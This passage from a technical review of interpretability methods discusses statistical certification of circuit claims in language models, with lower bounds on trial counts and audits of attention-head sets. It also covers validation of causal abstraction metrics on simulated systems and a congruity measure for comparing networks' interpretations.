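They consider rules that may stop after any trial and certify a claim. A rule has error level $\alpha$ if it certifies a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however long the experiment runs. The number of trials such a rule needs depends on how hard it is to tell the actual mechanism, $\theta$, from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. The information distance measures this:

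$$D^* = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(P^a_{\theta}\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\bigr).$$

Here $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms that make the claim false, $a$ ranges over the available interventions, and $w_a$ is the share of trials that use $a$. $P^a$ is the distribution of outcomes under $a$. The KL divergence is the average amount by which one trial raises the log odds of $\theta$ over $\theta'$. We take the maximum because the experimenter can choose the best mix of interventions.

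If $D^*$ is zero, a rule with error level $\alpha$ certifies the claim with probability at most $\alpha$ even when the claim is true, and more trials don't help. If $D^*$ is above zero, any rule that is sure to certify the claim eventually needs at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average. The reason is fairly simple. The rule certifies with probability 1 under the actual mechanism but at most $\alpha$ under each rival, so the accumulated evidence against each rival must average at least $\log(1/\alpha)$. Whatever the mix of interventions, some rival limits the evidence to about $D^*$ per trial.

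For example, take the claim that swapping two particular attention heads changes a model's answer as predicted more than 90% of the time, and suppose the true rate is 96.3%. The nearest rival has a rate of exactly 90%. A success multiplies the odds against this rival by 0.963/0.9, or 1.07, and a failure multiplies them by 0.037/0.1, or 0.37. The average gain per trial is

$$D^* = 0.963 \ln 1.07 + 0.037 \ln 0.37 \approx 0.028.$$

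With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\log(1/\alpha)$ is about 3.0, so establishing the claim takes at least 106 trials on average. If the true rate were 90.53%, $D^*$ would be 0.00016 and the minimum would be about 19,000 trials. Halving a small gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the minimum number of trials.

Both rates come from real models with the GPT-2 small design. In simulated audits, He and colleagues' certificates needed medians of 528 and 93,916 trials, about five times the minimum in each case. Part of the excess arises because the success rates aren't known in advance. He and colleagues prove that a suitable rule gets arbitrarily close to the bound as $\alpha$ shrinks toward zero, but at 0.05 it can still be far above it. In one of their illustrations with four candidates, the average number of trials was 4.65 times the bound at about that level.

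### Two networks with the same input–output behavior

He and colleagues also built two networks for which $D^*$ is exactly zero. Each has four on–off units. In one network, each unit turns on when an odd number of the other three are on, with occasional errors. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, also with errors. If the experimenter sets the input unit and reads the output unit two updates later, the output equals the input 57.8% of the time in both networks, whatever states the other units were in.

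The claim is that the first network is "integrated", meaning roughly that every way of cutting it into parts destroys some of its causal structure. The chain is not integrated, because nothing feeds into its first unit, so cutting the connections into that unit destroys none of its causal structure. These input–output trials cannot establish the claim, because no number of them changes the odds between the two networks.

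Recording one interior unit after the first update distinguishes the chain from the other network. In the chain, unit 2 usually copies unit 1. In the other network, unit 2 also depends on units 3 and 4, and when those two differ, it usually takes the opposite value from unit 1. Even if the sensor misreads a tenth of the trials, the expected evidence reaches odds of 20:1 in about 17 trials. Nearly all of this evidence comes from starting states where units 3 and 4 differ, so using only those states would take about 9 trials.

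Those 17 trials compare only two named networks. Certifying integration would require ruling out every network that is not integrated, and some of these may resemble the first network much more closely than the chain does. The two networks' behavior matches at a delay of two updates but not at one or three, so behavior can still distinguish them. However, He and colleagues prove that for any delay chosen in advance, every recurrent network of this type has a larger feed-forward counterpart with the same behavior.

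An experiment that records only predictions also cannot distinguish Newton's iteration from the matching gradient descent. Here the earlier label flip tells them apart, in place of the interior recording.

### Equally accurate networks with circuits of different sizes

The next experiments concern the smallest set of components that carries a given variable. He and his colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence of bits has contained an odd number of 1s so far. They ran a network on two different opening sequences, copied the values of some hidden units from one run into the other, and let the network read the rest of the sequence. They counted a set of units as sufficient if the output then followed the copied values more than 90% of the time.

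All 30 networks were 100% accurate. The smallest sufficient set had two units in 10 networks, three in 19, and four in one. These numbers have no sampling error because He and colleagues calculated the success rate of every subset over all 512 combinations of beginnings and endings.

Accuracy therefore does not determine how many units carry the variable. But the variable is the same in every network, and all 30 could be following the same procedure, which stores whether the count of 1s is odd and flips the stored value at each 1. This measure of size also depends on counting individual units. A rotation of the hidden values might put the variable into a single coordinate in all 30 networks, which would remove the difference in size.

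The measured circuit size also depends on the choice of threshold. He and colleagues followed one language model on the indirect object task through the second half of its training. Its best pair of heads succeeded 95.8% of the time at first, then 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and finally 96.3%. With a threshold of 95%, the circuit size went from two heads to three and back to two, although the model's accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. This is weak evidence that the mechanism changed twice.

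### Auditing claims about language models

He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, naming a country's capital, and multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they used a search to find small candidate sets of attention heads and a pilot experiment to estimate the sets' success rates. Before the audit, they wrote down claims of the form "at most $k$ heads suffice" and a forecast of the number of trials. Each trial used a freshly drawn pair of prompts.

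The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions per claim. The three failures all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. The sets tested most had observed success rates between 98.04% and 98.10%. If those were the true rates, the formula gives a minimum of roughly 115,000 to 730,000 trials on average, and the budget was 200,000.

The 220 out of 223 result is weak evidence of how often researchers' claims about circuits are true, because He and colleagues registered a claim only if its best set had beaten the threshold by at least 0.2 percentage points in the pilot. The forecasts are more impressive. For 89% of the certified claims, the resources the audit needed fell within the forecast 80% range. The 5% error level applies to each claim separately, so a few false certificates among 220 would not be surprising. However, every certified set also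 beat its threshold on a new sample of prompts.

The usual practice is to measure success rates on a batch of prompts and report the best set. He and colleagues tested this on six models with the GPT-2 small design, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. The usual practice accepted such claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their certificates accepted no false claims in 3,600 audits. The certificates count only evidence gathered after the search has proposed a set, so a set gets no credit for scoring well by chance during the search.

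Showing that no smaller set suffices takes many more trials, because every smaller set has to be ruled out. Ruling out all single heads in a model took about a thousand trials, while ruling out all pairs took between 110,000 and 330,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of certificate together established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. For naming capitals, that size was two heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and three in the 0.5B and 3B versions, though all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

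### What a certified claim leaves open

None of these certificates identifies an algorithm. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set for the indirect object task has three heads, while the circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the same task have around a thousand edges. The numbers differ so much because Chen and colleagues switched off everything outside the circuit, whereas He and colleagues left the rest of the model running and changed only the heads' outputs at the last word. Their three heads carry the deciding information about which name later heads should avoid, but the task also depends on the rest of the model. A certificate that one set of heads suffices also doesn't rule out other sufficient sets.

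As He and colleagues point out, their certificates need only a stream of successes and failures, so they work equally well for directions found by a trained map. This includes spurious directions. Sutter and colleagues' maps for Llama, which made a carry change the answer by an arbitrary number such as 7, worked on at least 96.6% of tests. Certifying that such a map works more than 90% of the time takes at least about 95 trials. A researcher could easily do this and still be wrong to conclude that the model adds 7 when it carries.

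The guarantee also depends on which mechanisms the researcher considers possible. Suppose a network's noisy predictions fit three iterations of Newton's method, and the only other candidate is three steps of plain gradient descent. Then $D^*$ is above zero on suitable data, and the researcher can certify "Newton". If we add the matching eight steps of gradient descent as a candidate, $D^*$ drops to zero on the same data.

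He and colleagues give an example of four equally reliable parity units whose integration is 1.13 bits. If the researcher knows that the units are equally reliable, an experiment can certify any level below 1.13 bits. If the reliabilities might differ, no experiment can certify more than 0.33 bits, however many trials it includes, because the slightest drop in one unit's reliability would lower the true value to about that level.

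The audits of language models assume less about the mechanism, but they assume that the prompts come from a fixed source. For the indirect object task, the source was a set of twelve sentence templates filled with 149 names. The certificates don't cover other phrasings, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher found different circuits for different phrasings of a grammar task.

### Testing the tests on systems with known explanations

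A certificate can guarantee that a score is high, but the score must also measure the right thing. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level explanation is known. The systems include transistor voltages that implement logic gates, a gas that follows the gas laws, and a transformer compiled from a short sorting program. For each system, they made invalid versions of the correct explanation and checked whether the metrics could detect the fault.

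They also designed six harder cases, in which the fault is invisible in ordinary observations or appears only under particular interventions. IIA detected two of the six. One reason is that it checks only the final output, so it can miss errors in intermediate variables. Only their own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. To calculate it, they set some of the explanation's variables to chosen values, put the system into a matching low-level state, and measure how far the results differ. They also add random disturbances to the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Without these disturbances, CAE missed two of the six.

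An explanation of a logic network might omit a neuron that is off for every ordinary input but would reverse the answer if it were on. Disturbing the neuron exposes the omission. Whether the omission makes the explanation wrong is debatable because the network never uses this neuron in practice, which is also the issue in the dispute over dormant pathways. In one of the six cases, the disturbances also raised the error of the valid explanation, which made the invalid one harder to detect.

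When scores from an explanation already known to be valid were available for comparison, about 30 interventions per score were enough to separate valid from invalid explanations for most systems. This is far fewer than the audits above require, but a researcher with an unfamiliar network has no known valid explanation to compare against.

The number of interventions needed also depends on how often a false explanation fails. Méloux and colleagues tested this on transformers compiled to rank the numbers in a sequence, using a false explanation that fails only when the first number is the smallest. In a sequence of ten numbers, this happens a tenth of the time. The chance of missing the failure in $n$ random trials is $0.9^n$, which falls below 5% at 29 trials. The measured number of trials needed rose in proportion to the length of the sequence, as expected from this calculation.

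The formula from He and colleagues gives the same answer. If an explanation never fails, the nearest rival to the claim "it fails less than 10% of the time" fails exactly 10% of the time, so $D^*$ is $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105, and the minimum is 28.4 trials. Random testing can't certify the claim "it never fails" if failures can be arbitrarily rare, because there are then rivals at every distance down to zero. A causal abstraction in the strict sense requires every intervention to match, so for most networks a sample can establish only an approximate version.

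CAE also takes the translation between the system and the explanation as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE does not exclude translations contrived to pass the test, so the problem with unrestricted alignment maps remains.

### Comparing two networks without naming their algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask the easier question of whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it may be. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behavior on the task. They then check whether each network's activations are closer to its own variants' or to the other network's. Two sets of activations are closer if a linear map converts one into the other with less error.

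If the two networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, and the score, called congruity, is near 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

The method was calibrated on the 600 permutation checkers described in the opening section. Congruity was high between networks built on the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between networks built on different sorting procedures, and only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. This is an advance over accuracy, which could not distinguish these networks.

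The results for language models are harder to interpret. On the indirect object task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, either of which could make their activations less similar. A better test would compare models from one family that are known to use different algorithms.

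The method requires knowing which components are irrelevant, and Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits. Searches for this circuit in GPT-2 small can give very different results, so choosing a different circuit might change the score. Sun and Toneva also say that finding two networks equivalent does not reveal what either one computes. The method could still let researchers interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one.

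For regression solvers, the outcome would depend on the prompts. Network A from earlier runs gradient descent, and network B runs Newton's iteration. If only the labels vary across prompts, with the example inputs and query fixed, everything either network stores is a constant or a linear function of the labels. A linear map plus a constant can then turn either network's activations into the other's, so the comparison would show no difference. If the example inputs also vary, network B's estimate of the inverse matrix changes from prompt to prompt, and no linear map can recover it from network A's weights and labels.
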